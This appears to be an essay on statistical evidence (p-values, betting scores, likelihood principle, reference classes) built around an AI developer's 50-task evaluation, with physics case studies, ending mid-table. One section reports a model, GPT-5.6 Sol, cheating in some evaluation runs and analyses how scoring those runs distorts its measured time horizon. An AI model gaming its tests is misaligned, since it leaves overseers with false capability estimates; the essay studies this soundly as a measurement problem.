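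Shafer says that a betting score is simpler than a p-value because it reports the result of a single bet, while a p-value depends on a whole family of tests. If the sceptic declared the bet on 0.45 in advance, the bet multiplied the stake by 17, and readers can understand that without imagining further runs. People also know that a bet can succeed by luck, so they are less likely to mistake the result for proof.

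But people can count the win as evidence only if they have a reason to think that a wrong forecast explains it better than luck does. They could say that a fair bet rarely pays this much, which is an error probability, or that the score was 17 times as probable at a rate of 0.45, which is a likelihood ratio. Both reasons raise the old disagreement about what such probabilities mean for a single case. Grünwald and colleagues say that followers of Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys can each interpret e-values in their own way, and they present this as an advantage. It may help the three camps agree on a method, but it also suggests that the bet has not given the result a new meaning.

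The best argument for betting is that it holds forecasters to their own probabilities, whether they forecast a single score or a series. A developer who forecasts a rate of exactly 0.30 has implicitly offered to sell the bet at that price, and can't object afterwards that probability has no meaning for a single test.

The factor still depends on which bet the sceptic chose. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, says that researchers need a reason, connected with the aims of their study, for using one betting score over the countless others. The developer could reasonably aim to detect a rate high enough to matter for the safeguards. That aim would justify a bet on 0.45, but not a bet on 0.46 chosen after the test. If nobody placed a bet before the test, there is no betting score to report.

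Greenland also wants to see betting applied where the assumptions behind the forecast are uncertain. If the forecast is right, a factor of 17 or more should occur at most 6% of the time. With the strong clumping described earlier, it would occur about 10% of the time at a success rate of exactly 0.30, because the binomial formula would have set the wrong odds. If the developer offered the uncertain forecast, Beta(9, 21), instead of the exact one, the same belief in a rate of 0.45 would multiply the stake by only 4.8.

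## Whether results that did not occur are part of the evidence

The developer's p-value of 0.012 includes the probabilities of 24, 25 and every higher score, although the model solved only 23 tasks. A Bayes factor uses only the probability of 23, so the two camps disagree about whether it matters when the developer meant to stop testing, and about how to treat a score that someone picked out of many.

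### The likelihood principle

Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails, with the third tail on the last toss. The test hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the suspicion is that it favours heads. If the tosser had planned twelve tosses, the results at least as extreme are nine, ten, eleven and twelve heads, and the one-sided p-value is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.073

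If the tosser had instead planned to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those with nine or more heads before that tail. They occur when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails:

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 = 0.033

The same twelve tosses are significant at the 5% level under one plan but not the other, even though the two experiments would have looked identical to someone watching.

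The likelihoods under the two plans differ only by a constant factor. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the result has probability 220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 under the first plan and 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 under the second. The 220 counts every order of nine heads and three tails, and the 55 counts only the orders that end in a tail. Neither number depends on θ, so both cancel when we compare two values of θ. Under either plan, the result is 4.8 times as probable with θ = 0.75 as with a fair coin.

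According to the likelihood principle, two results are the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Anyone who relies on Bayes' theorem with a prior that doesn't depend on the experiment has to accept this, because the constant cancels from the posterior odds. The principle takes the statistical model as given, and Mayo (2014) argues in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* that it does not apply while the model is in doubt. Box could therefore use Bayes' theorem for estimation and still take into account scores that did not occur when checking a model.

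The developer's p-value changes less with the stopping plan than the coin tosser's does. It is 0.012 whether the plan was to run 50 tasks or to stop at the 23rd success, and it would be 0.009 if the developer had planned to stop at the 27th failure.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum published a proof that seemed to require everyone to accept the likelihood principle. He derived it from two ideas that many non-Bayesians accept. One is that a summary which keeps all the information about θ can replace the full data. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one actually run matters. Mayo objects that the proof requires treating a result both as part of an imaginary mixture of experiments and as the product of one known experiment, and that these treatments conflict. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, defend the proof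 and say that she has changed the meaning of the first idea. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objects instead that the theorem leaves out a necessary assumption. Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle because it gave him no control over the probability of error. Bayesians don't need his proof, so the dispute mainly affects people who want to reject both Bayesian priors and the likelihood principle.

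### Jeffreys's objection and the reply

Jeffreys complained in 1939 that people who use p-values may reject a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results that never happened. He wrote that this "seems a remarkable procedure," in a passage that *Sir Harold Jeffreys’ (tail area) one-liner* (2016) quotes.

Two forecasters could both give a score of 23 a probability of 0.0067 but disagree about higher scores. The first gives scores of 24 or more a probability of 0.0056, as the binomial formula does, and the second gives them 0.10. If the score is 23, the p-values are 0.012 and 0.107, so a test at the 5% level rejects only the first forecast. Yet both forecasters predicted the actual score equally well, and the first was more accurate about the higher scores, which did not occur. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance* turns the objection into a rule that if two models predicted the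 data equally well, the data do not change their relative plausibility.

Jeffreys also saw no use in rejecting a hypothesis without something to put in its place. In *Theory of Probability* he claimed that a modern significance test would have rejected every law of gravitation at every date in history. Nobody could use Newton's law to explain a slow disturbance in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn until Laplace did so a century later. Jeffreys thought astronomers were still right to keep using the law, because they had no better one.

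Mayo and Hand use an argument from a 1974 textbook by Cox and David Hinkley to answer the objection about results that did not occur. A developer who treats 23 as evidence against the forecast would have to treat 24, 25 and every higher score as even stronger evidence. The p-value is then the probability that this developer would find evidence against a correct forecast. The calculation includes scores that did not occur because they show how often this way of judging would lead to a mistake. With the second forecaster, it would lead to a mistake almost 11% of the time, so the same score is weaker evidence against that forecast.

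This reply makes sense of the calculation, but it assumes that a method's error rate affects the strength of the evidence from one score, which Jeffreys denied. It also makes the p-value depend on what the investigator would have done with other data, as in the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided value. Cox (1982), in *Statistical significance tests*, calls that choice largely a matter of convention. If the investigator never thought about it beforehand, there may be no fact about which value is right.

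For a single planned test, the disagreement may make little practical difference. Jeffreys reported that he had tried his own tests on many problems Fisher had worked on and had not yet found a case where he and Fisher reached different decisions. The two approaches differ much more when someone looks at the data repeatedly or picks one result out of many.

### Optional stopping

Doctors who run a trial often look at the results as they come in, partly because they don't want to keep giving patients the worse treatment. If they test for significance at every look and stop at the first significant result, they have several chances of a false alarm. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) examines whether the added risk becomes serious only after a very large number of tests.

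Repeated testing quickly raises the chance of a false alarm. If normally distributed data arrive in equal batches and are tested at the 5% level after each batch, the overall chance of a false alarm is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. If testing can continue indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain. Investigators can compensate by using a stricter threshold for each test. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with showing that a threshold of 1.07% for each of ten tests keeps the overall chance at 5%.

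In the 50-task example, suppose the developer checks the score after every ten tasks and stops as soon as the one-sided p-value is below 0.05. The developer would then stop with at least 6 successes in 10 tasks, 10 in 20, 14 in 30, 18 in 40 or 21 in 50. Each check by itself has a false alarm rate below 5%, but the five checks together have a rate of about 11%.

Bayesians reply that the developer's reason for stopping doesn't change what the data show about the success rate. The decision to stop depended only on results already in the data, so it can change the likelihood only by a constant factor. Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded that n observations mean exactly what they would have meant if the researcher had planned on n from the start. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book, Anscombe (1963) likewise wanted the likelihood principle to replace Neyman–Pearson error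 rates in interpreting data.

Mayo illustrates the conflict with a researcher who keeps measuring until the average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which in this case takes 169 measurements. Even if the true mean is zero, this researcher is certain to reach that point eventually. Cox considered the example enough to refute the likelihood principle. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who defend the principle, blamed the significance level instead.

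Whether a Bayesian would be misled depends on the prior. Armitage pointed out in 1962 that such a researcher always ends up fairly sure that the mean is not zero if the prior is spread evenly over all possible means. Jerome Cornfield replied that anyone who worries about this must think the mean might be exactly zero, and should give that value some prior probability. With half the prior probability on zero and the rest on the unit-information prior used earlier for the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, the 169 measurements favour zero by about 1.9 to 1. Mayo objects that this protection comes from the high prior probability on zero, which also makes small real effects easy to miss.

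The limit on false alarms for bets also applies to a Bayes factor if the analyst states the alternative in advance. The limit holds no matter when the developer stops, because a gambler at fair odds gains nothing on average by choosing when to leave. A developer who uses such a Bayes factor can therefore stop at any time, but one who reports a p-value must also report the plan for stopping.

### One score chosen from many

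Suppose that the developer ran twelve independent evaluations like the 50-task test, and that the forecast was right for all of them. The chance that at least one gives a score of 23 or more is

1 − (1 − 0.0123)^12 = 0.14

The developer would have to ignore any score below 25 to keep the overall false alarm rate below 5%. Particle physicists make a similar correction when they search many places for a new particle. With selection, unlike optional stopping, the other eleven scores did occur, but a reader who sees only the highest one doesn't know what they were.

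A Bayesian who has all twelve scores does not correct the Bayes factor for this score. The other eleven affect the prior instead. If those eleven forecasts came true, the developer's forecasts are probably good, and the prior probability that this forecast was wrong might fall from 10% to 5%. The factor of 2.9 from the even spread would then raise it to 13%, compared with 25% before.

The prior can also correct for searching through a huge number of hypotheses. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always the rival hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did. Under the hypothesis that the model was bound to solve these 23 tasks and fail the other 27, the observed pattern is about 16 quadrillion times as probable as under the forecast. But there are 2^50 such hypotheses, one for each possible pattern of results. If a Bayesian gives them equal prior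 probability, the observed pattern is only 14 times as probable under the whole set as under the forecast, the same factor as for a success rate of 0.50.

Mayo thinks that relying on the prior misplaces the problem. She compares the search to a marksman who fires at a wall, draws a circle around a cluster of bullet holes and claims to be a good shot. Her objection is that this procedure could not have shown him to be a bad shot. His claim may still be easy to believe, since he may well be a good one. She adds that a Bayesian who lowers a prior because of how someone ran the experiment is inconsistent, and quotes Lindley, who asked why knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it. Her objection is persuasive when the selected claim is plausible. Most people would readily believe that a new model is better than forecast at one kind of task, so a very low prior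 would be hard to justify.

A Bayesian can avoid this difficulty by modelling how the developer chose what to report. The data are then "the highest of twelve scores was 23", which has a probability of 0.073 if all twelve success rates are 0.30. If one of the twelve is 0.46 and nobody knows which, the probability is 0.136. The Bayes factor is

0.136 / 0.073 = 1.9

compared with 17 for a test that the developer ran alone. This calculation weakens the evidence without making the claim itself less believable beforehand. It also requires the number of evaluations, which is what an error statistician would ask for.

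The two approaches still differ if the developer publishes all twelve scores. An error statistician would correct the score of 23 if the developer singled it out because it was high. A Bayesian would interpret each score separately, apart from any effect on the priors.

### A reader who sees one reported score

Even if every forecast is right, the chance of at least one score as high as 23 reaches 50% with 56 evaluations. A reader who sees only the 23 can't tell how many evaluations were run.

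A dated list made before testing would settle most of this. It should name every evaluation, its forecast, the number of tasks or the rule for stopping, and the score the developer intended to report. Mayo notes that US law already requires clinical trials to specify in advance the outcomes they will measure. A list made afterwards is much less useful because the developer could leave out evaluations, so someone else should keep the list, or at least be able to compare it with a log of the runs. The p-value of 0.012 needs no correction if the list shows a single evaluation with 50 planned tasks, but if it shows twelve evaluations, the reader needs the other eleven scores.

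Without a list of the developer's evaluations, a Bayesian has to guess whether the 23 was the only score or the highest of several. Someone who thinks it equally likely that it was the only score or the highest of twelve gets a Bayes factor of about 3 for the claim that one of the success rates is 0.46. That figure depends heavily on the guess about the developer's conduct, and the score provides little evidence of whether the guess is right. An error statistician can't determine the severity of the test until the developer discloses how many evaluations there were.

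## Which repetitions matter when a test is done once

A complete list of evaluations would remove the doubt about selection, but the p-value of 0.012 would still describe what happens over many tests, and the developer ran only one. In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Peirce asked why such a figure should guide someone who will get only one try.

### Peirce's two packs of cards

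Suppose a man must draw one card from either of two packs. One has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black and one red. A red card will make him happy forever, and a black one miserable. Obviously he should choose the mostly red pack. But Peirce thought a probability describes how often a kind of inference turns out right in the long run, and this man has no long run. If he draws the one black card, it won't help him that 25 out of 26 such draws would have been red.

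Peirce concluded that nobody can be fully logical while caring only about their own fate. Everyone dies after a limited number of risky choices, so everyone is to some extent in this man's position. All people together make an indefinitely large number of such choices, so someone who cares about the whole community has a reason to follow the rule that works best for it. This is a good argument for a health service that treats millions of patients, but a weak one for the man with the cards, because he would be just as foolish to choose the mostly black pack if he were completely selfish.

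The 96% chance of a red card is close to the 97% that the developer gave to the expected range. The man can count the cards in each pack, but the developer has a harder task. To say that a score of 23 or more would occur 1.2% of the time, the developer has to imagine a series of tests and decide what stays the same from one to the next. Neyman defined probability as a relative frequency in a "specified hypothetical series of instances", so on his view there is no probability until someone specifies the series. Statisticians call the set of repetitions, real or imagined, the reference class.

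### Pearson's naval shells

In a 1947 paper that Mayo quotes at length, Pearson contrasted making repeated decisions about the results of a routine procedure with applying statistics to "an isolated investigation of considerable importance". He admitted that someone in the second situation who hears about the long run will reply that "we never should carry out a precisely similar trial again".

Pearson's example of an isolated investigation came from his wartime work. Testers fired twelve armour-piercing naval shells of one kind and eight of another at a plate. Two of the twelve and five of the eight failed to perforate it. Shells vary even when the manufacturer controls production well, so he asked how much of the difference this variation could explain.

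He gave two answers, 0.052 and 0.025, which come from different imaginary repetitions. The figure of 0.052 follows if seven of the 20 shells fail in every repetition and chance decides only which seven. There are 77,520 ways to choose them, and the twelve shells of the first kind have two failures or fewer in 4,040 of these:

(8 + 336 + 3,696) / 77,520 = 0.052

The other analysis used a method by the statistician George Barnard. It fixes only the number of shells of each kind, so the total number of failures can also vary. The probability then depends on the unknown failure rate, but it is at most 0.025.

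An automatic 5% rule would therefore reject the hypothesis of equal quality under one analysis but not the other. Pearson wrote that no responsible statistician would follow such a rule in this kind of investigation. Either figure raised considerable doubt that the shells were equally good. (His printed conclusion reverses the two kinds of shell. He had switched from counting failures to counting successes, as the blog post *Performance or Probativeness?* points out.) His advice works well when the figures are this close, but it is less helpful when one reference class makes a result unremarkable and another makes it very rare.

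Pearson also asked why anyone uses these rules for an isolated set of data. One possible reason was that imagining repetitions helps people think clearly about the case at hand. The other was that someone who applies them in many investigations will make few mistakes in the long run. He declined to choose between them, writing that he "should not care to dogmatize".

Mayo thinks his handling of the shells shows that he favoured clear thinking. She compares a test result to an exam mark. Suppose a student passes with 65%, and we then learn that students who know only a fifth of the material often get 65% on this exam. We would trust this student's mark less, even though the student took the exam only once and we learned only about other students. This gives Peirce a better answer than the appeal to the community, since we can use the frequency to judge what the mark shows about this student.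 But it works only if the other students took a relevantly similar exam.

### Neyman's long run of different tests

Neyman took up the other justification thirty years after Pearson's paper. *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?* (Rubin, 2020) quotes his answer at length. Neyman was tired of hearing that error rates make sense only for someone who tests the same hypothesis against the same alternative many times. He considered a long sequence of unrelated tests in astronomy, highway traffic, radiation biology and the problems of big cities, which he called "human experience". Researchers choose a different significance level for each test, depending on how serious each kind of mistake would be. Neyman argued that the overall frequency of false alarms will be close to the average of the levels they chose.

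Suppose an institute runs 300 independent tests, 100 at each of the levels 0.05, 0.012 and 0.001, and the test hypothesis is true every time. The institute should expect about six false alarms, or 2.1%, even if no two tests are alike. If some hypotheses are false, it should expect fewer, because only a true hypothesis can produce a false alarm.

Rubin objects that such an average describes the researcher, not the hypothesis. If John's average level is 0.05 and Tina's is 0.005, John will probably have raised more false alarms over his career, but this does not give the error rate of any one of Tina's tests. That is true, but it is a weak criticism of Neyman, who said he was leaving aside error in a particular test. Averaging tests also leaves each test's own level unchanged. Neyman showed what he had set out to prove, that the long run does not have to consist of copies of one test.

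His answer has the same limit as Peirce's. A regulator that applies the rule to hundreds of companies' models has good reason to care about the average, but the developer of one model may not care how often astronomers are wrong. Neyman seems to have known this, since he then asked whether his answer was satisfactory and called that "a subjective matter".

### Fisher's objection to "the same population"

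In 1955, Fisher attacked the phrases "repeated sampling from the same population", "errors of the second kind" and "inductive behaviour". Rubin reconstructs his objection to the first using Fisher's other writings. Suppose a quality controller tests 100 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000. The controller knows exactly which bulbs belong to the batch, so it is clear what drawing another sample would mean. Fisher accepted this use of repeated sampling, and wrote that he was thankful for it whenever he travelled by air.

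A scientist has no such batch. Fisher wrote in 1956 that the scientist's population is hypothetical, that "it could be defined in many ways", and that the first definition to come to mind may be quite misleading. Rubin gives the example of a researcher who compares the self-esteem of men and women in a sample of first-year psychology students. The population could be the first-year psychology students at that university, all psychology students, or young people in general. If the students had just taken a course on women's empowerment, that might matter more than their year of study.

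The developer has the same difficulty. The imaginary repetitions could use the same 50 tasks or new ones, the same prompts or different ones, and the same model or another that the company trained the same way, and a success rate of 0.30 means something different in each case.

The replies at the time hardly addressed this objection. Pearson mainly corrected Fisher's account of the theory's origins and purpose. In 1956 Neyman discussed four of Fisher's points, but not repeated sampling, and said that earlier papers had already dealt with many of the others. He mentioned in passing repeated samples "from the same or from different populations", an idea he later developed into his long run of different tests.

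Neyman also explained why he would not attach a probability to a particular result. If a quantity varies symmetrically around zero, the probability that it will be negative is one half. But once someone observes +1.72, it makes no sense to say that this value has a one-half probability of being negative. He thought Fisher made this mistake by giving a 95% probability to an interval calculated from one set of data.

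Rubin concludes that neither Neyman nor Pearson answered the objection. In his view, people may imagine equivalent repetitions only if they are sure which conditions matter, and a researcher by definition isn't sure. This requirement is too strict, because a developer can calculate what would happen if the tasks were independent and the success rate were 0.30, while doubting both assumptions and checking them separately.

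Fisher also needed imaginary repetitions, since a p-value is a probability over results that might have occurred. Rubin explains that Fisher defined it relative to a population of samples "in all relevant respects like that observed", and treated the choice of relevant respects as an educated guess. Fisher also required that the researcher know of no subset of that population that would give a substantively different result. For example, a researcher who knows that men have higher self-esteem than women only among young people can't claim that men in general have higher self-esteem than women.

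### The plant that died

*The Meaning of a Significance Level* (Barnard, 1947) modifies an example from a letter Fisher sent Barnard to show how much the choice of repetitions can matter. A bag holds chrysanthemum seeds that produce either white or purple flowers. To test whether the two colours are equally common, someone picks ten seeds at random and plants them. Nine plants grow to maturity, all of them white. White and purple plants are equally likely to survive.

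If nine plants grow in every repetition, the probability that all nine are white is 1/2^9. Nine purple plants would be equally surprising, so the significance level is 2/2^9, or 0.39%. But if somebody planted ten more seeds, all ten might grow, or only six. Let p be the probability that a plant grows. The results at least as striking as this one are nine plants of a single colour and ten plants of a single colour, and their total probability is

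(p/2)^9 × (20 − 19p)

Nobody knows p, so Barnard used 18/19, the value that makes this probability largest. The significance level is then 0.24%, which is lower because some of the repetitions now end with too few plants to give such a striking result.

According to Barnard, the right figure depends on why the tenth plant died. If the bag contained some dead seeds that nobody could tell from the live ones, another ten seeds might include any number of dead ones, and the level is 0.24%. If the statistician trod on the plant while running for a bus, he can be more careful next time. The experiment is then equivalent to one with nine seeds, and the level is 0.39%. (Pearson suggested an intermediate case, in which the culprit was the statistician's three-year-old son.)

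A soil pest is harder to classify. If pests strike randomly at a steady rate, they are part of the chance in the experiment, like the dead seeds. If they come and go in predictable cycles, there may be no stable probability of survival to put into the formula. Barnard cautiously chose to treat the pest like the careless statistician and imagine repetitions with better pest control than anyone had at the time.

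Barnard called the difference between the two levels negligible in practice, though he said it could be larger in other cases. The example is still awkward for anyone who thinks a p-value measures the evidence in the data, because the nine white flowers are the same in every version and the cause of the tenth plant's death had nothing to do with its colour.

Barnard described the choice as deciding where the experiment ends and the outside world begins. The bag of seeds is a nearly closed system, and its chance variation comes from inside it. Where outside influences get in, he recommended artificial randomization, which he compared to a shock absorber because it spreads their effects evenly. The reference class is then an ideal set of repetitions in which the outside accidents recur exactly while the random allocation varies. The developer in the 50-task example randomized nothing, so there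 is no random allocation to define the repetitions.

### Two measuring instruments

David Cox made the best-known case for narrowing the reference class in 1958. In his example, a researcher wants to know whether some quantity is zero or positive, and tosses a coin to decide which of two instruments to use. Suppose the precise instrument has a standard deviation of 1 and the rough one 10. The researcher knows which instrument the coin selected.

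Neyman and Pearson's theory says to choose the rule with the greatest power for a given false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is 5% over all repetitions, including repetitions of the coin toss, and the alternative is a true value of 10, the best rule is roughly this:

| | Reject zero above | False alarm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough instrument | 12.8 | 10% | 0.39 |
| Precise instrument | 5.1 | almost 0% | almost 1 |
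| Average over the coin toss | | 5% | 0.69 |

A researcher who instead uses a 5% test for whichever instrument the coin selects gets an average power of only 0.63. The combined rule is therefore better over the whole series, but it leads to absurd conclusions in particular cases. With the precise instrument, a reading of 4 is four standard deviations above zero, yet the researcher following the rule would not reject zero. With the rough instrument, the researcher would report a false alarm rate of 5%, although the rate with that instrument is 10%.

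Cox accepted that the combined rule might suit someone who wanted only good long-run performance, but he thought it was no good for learning from the data at hand. For that purpose, statisticians should condition on the instrument used, which means restricting the imaginary repetitions to that instrument. They lose no information about the quantity, because the coin toss had nothing to do with its value. Mayo attributes tests of this kind to the decision framework. She thinks they arise when people fix the error rates without first asking which results are less consistent with the hypothesis.

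The same reasoning can change the developer's p-value. Suppose that half of the tasks in a very large pool are easy and half are hard, and that on the forecast a model solves easy ones with probability 0.50 and hard ones with probability 0.10. If the developer draws 50 tasks at random, the average success rate is 0.30 and the p-value for a score of 23 is 0.012, as before. But suppose this draw happened to contain 32 easy tasks and 18 hard ones. The forecast for these particular tasks is then

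32 × 0.50 + 18 × 0.10 = 17.8

and a score of 23 or more has a probability of 0.065. Over repetitions that draw new tasks each time, 0.012 is correct, and over repetitions with this mixture of tasks, 0.065 is correct. A developer who knows the mixture should use 0.065. Otherwise, the luck of drawing easy tasks would count as evidence that the model is more capable than expected.

It isn't obvious where to stop narrowing the class. The developer could also condition on each task's subject, its length and the wording of the prompt. Each step makes the repetitions more like the actual test, but also requires a probability of success for a more specific kind of task, which the developer may not be able to estimate from past results. At the extreme, the only repetition that matches the actual test in every respect is the test itself, which scored 23, so the frequency of that score is 100%. Fisher's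 condition about known subsets is a reasonable place to stop, but it makes the p-value depend on what the developer knows.

### Runs in which the model cheated

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, faced a more serious version of Barnard's problem in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some of the runs, and its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

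Discarding the runs in which a model cheated assumes that cheating, like the accident with the statistician's foot, is unrelated to what is being measured. Barnard could ignore the dead plant because white and purple plants were equally likely to survive. But a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve honestly, in which case discarding those runs removes mostly failures and makes the time horizon too long. Counting every such run as a failure can make it too short, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes changes the quantity being measured to how often the model passes by any means, including cheating.

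More runs of the same test wouldn't settle the matter, because testers would have to make the same choice about each new run that involved cheating. Pearson's advice not to worry about which analysis to use doesn't help either, because the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest.

The 50-task example shows how such a choice can create or remove a surprise. Suppose that the model cheated on four of the 23 tasks it solved:

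| Treatment of the four runs | Result | Probability of so high a score at a rate of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 19 of 50 | 0.14 |
| Discard | 19 of 46 | 0.068 |
| Count as successes | 23 of 50 | 0.012 |

The score is outside the expected range only if cheating counts as success. The developer should therefore count cheating the same way it was counted for the forecast. If the 0.30 came from earlier models whose cheating went unnoticed and counted as success, 23 is the right score to compare with it. If the testers of those models counted cheating as failure, the right score is 19, which is within the expected range. If nobody knows how they counted it, the developer doesn't know what the forecast predicted.

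Deciding before the test how to treat the score would prevent the developer from picking whichever result looks best. Pearson wrote in 1962 that he and Neyman had seen planning and interpretation as parts of one whole, and had been much less interested in data "thrown at the statistician" afterwards. But a rule made in advance will not cover every way a new model might misbehave.

### Whether a Bayesian needs a reference class

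Rubin says that Bayesian methods, like Fisher's, avoid the objection about repeated sampling because they rely on the conditions and data of the actual test. They do avoid it in several of these examples. Peirce's man can have a degree of belief of 25/26 that he will draw red, and choose accordingly. A Bayesian with Cox's instruments uses the probability of the reading on the instrument that produced it and can ignore the other instrument.

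The seed example is also no problem for the Bayes factor. If white and purple plants are equally likely to survive, the probability that the tenth plant dies cancels out. Nine white flowers have a probability of 1/512 if the colours are equally common, and 1/10 if belief is spread evenly over all possible proportions. The Bayes factor against equal proportions is therefore about 51, whether a pest killed the tenth plant or the statistician stepped on it.

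The reference class returns when the Bayesian has to defend a prior. Suppose that the developer's 10% chance of a wrong forecast came from a record of 40 earlier forecasts, four of which failed. Eight of the 40 concerned models trained with the same new method as this one, and three of those eight failed. Another 20 concerned tasks of the same kind as these, and only one of those failed. With the Bayes factor of 2.9 from the even spread, the answer depends on which record supplies the prior:

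| Earlier forecasts used | Prior probability of a wrong forecast | After a score of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of task | 5% | 13% |
| All 40 | 10% | 25% |
| Same training method | 38% | 64% |

The eight forecasts for similar models seem the most relevant, but three failures in eight could easily be due to chance. A Bayesian can build a statistical model that combines the records and gives more weight to the closer cases, which usually gives an estimate between the extremes. Someone still has to judge which cases are close, and a single score of 23 provides little evidence about that.

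A subjective Bayesian such as Lindley could reply that a personal probability doesn't have to equal the frequency in any class, and that the developer should use all the records as information. This position is consistent, but a developer who wants to persuade a regulator that 10% is reasonable will have to cite some record, and the regulator can ask why the developer chose that one.

Bayesian methods do handle cheating better than choosing among three scores. The developer can estimate separately how often the model cheats and how often it solves tasks honestly, and include the uncertainty about whether it would have solved the four tasks without cheating. The developer would still have to decide whether the policy's limit of 0.40 applies only to honest solutions or to every task the model passes, including by cheating.

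## How single surprising results have turned out in science

The developer can look at what became of other surprising results instead of imagining repetitions of the 50-task test. In several well-known cases, physicists got a result far outside its expected range and later learned more about why. Physicists measure such surprises in standard deviations, called sigma. The developer's score of 23 was about 2.5 sigma above the expected score.

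### A loose cable and a six-sigma result

In September 2011, the team that ran OPERA, a neutrino detector in an underground laboratory in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos came from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 km away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) reported that they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and an uncertainty from the instruments of 7.4. The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six sigma from zero. Chance alone would produce a result this high about once in a billion experiments.

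An earlier measurement gave good reason to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million. Adam and colleagues declined to offer any theoretical interpretation and kept looking for a mistake.

They also repeated the measurement. The original beam came in long pulses, so they worked out the flight time statistically from more than 15,000 neutrinos. In October and November 2011, CERN sent very short pulses, which let the team match each neutrino to its own pulse. Twenty neutrinos arrived an average of 62.1 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds. This ruled out an error in the statistical treatment of the long pulses, but not an error in the clock, because both runs used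 the same one.

That winter, the team discovered that an optical cable leading to the clock was not properly connected. The bad connection delayed the time signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the flight look shorter than it was. The clock's oscillator also ran slightly fast, which partly offset the delay. To find out when the fault began, physicists looked at cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and another detector 160 metres away. The two detectors' clocks had disagreed from August 2008 until December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. OPERA had collected all its data within that period. After the corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 11 nanoseconds, so their speed was consistent with that of light.

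### A bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015, the ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider both reported more photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson, than expected. A new particle that decayed into two photons would produce an excess like this.

*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reported a local significance of 3.9 sigma for the bump, which means that known processes would produce an excess that large at that particular mass and width about once in 21,000 experiments. But ATLAS had searched all masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and all widths up to 10% of the mass, and would have reported a bump anywhere in that region.

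The physicists corrected for this by simulating many experiments in which no new particle existed. They found the most striking bump across the whole search region in each simulation, then counted how often it was at least as striking as the real one. This happened in about one experiment in 56, which corresponds to a global significance of 2.1 sigma. Searching in many places had made a false alarm about 370 times as likely. The correction has the same purpose as the one for choosing a score from twelve evaluations, but physicists can't simply count the places searched, because neighbouring masses share much of the same data.

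*LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) reports that the excess of photon pairs CMS saw near 750 GeV had a local significance of 3.4 sigma and a global significance of 1.6 sigma when CMS combined the new data with earlier runs. In *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016), the CMS Collaboration called the excess modest and said that more data were needed.

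Some theorists were less cautious. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) argued that the two experiments' combined result was strong evidence for new physics because it exceeded three sigma even after the correction. The argument had some merit, since once ATLAS had an excess at 750 GeV, an excess at the same place in CMS needed much less correction. But a broad bump fitted the ATLAS data best, while a narrow one fitted the CMS data best. The correction also covered only the search for photon pairs, although both experiments look for new particles in many other ways.

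Physicists also disputed the expected number of photon pairs, which ATLAS had estimated by fitting a smooth curve to the data. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) fitted a more flexible curve and found that the local significance fell from 3.9 to 2 sigma. ATLAS had tested whether a more complex curve was needed and found that it was not.

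Within months, ATLAS had collected almost four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015. Lenzi (2016), in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, reported no significant excess near the old bump in the new data. With both years combined, the largest deviation between 700 and 800 GeV was 2.3 sigma locally and less than one sigma globally. CMS also found no excess near 750 GeV in its new data (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016). Its largest new bump, at 620 GeV, was up to 2.7 sigma locally but less than one sigma globally. ATLAS had found no fault in its photon measurements, so the original bump was probably due to chance.

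### When the expected value was wrong

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet. Its magnetic strength differs slightly from the simplest prediction, and physicists call the difference its anomaly, or g-2. They can measure it very precisely and also calculate it from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. In 2021, the Muon g-2 Collaboration at Fermilab, near Chicago, confirmed an earlier measurement that had been too high for the theory. In units of 10⁻¹¹, the values then and in 2025 were:

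| Year | Measured average | Calculated value | Difference |
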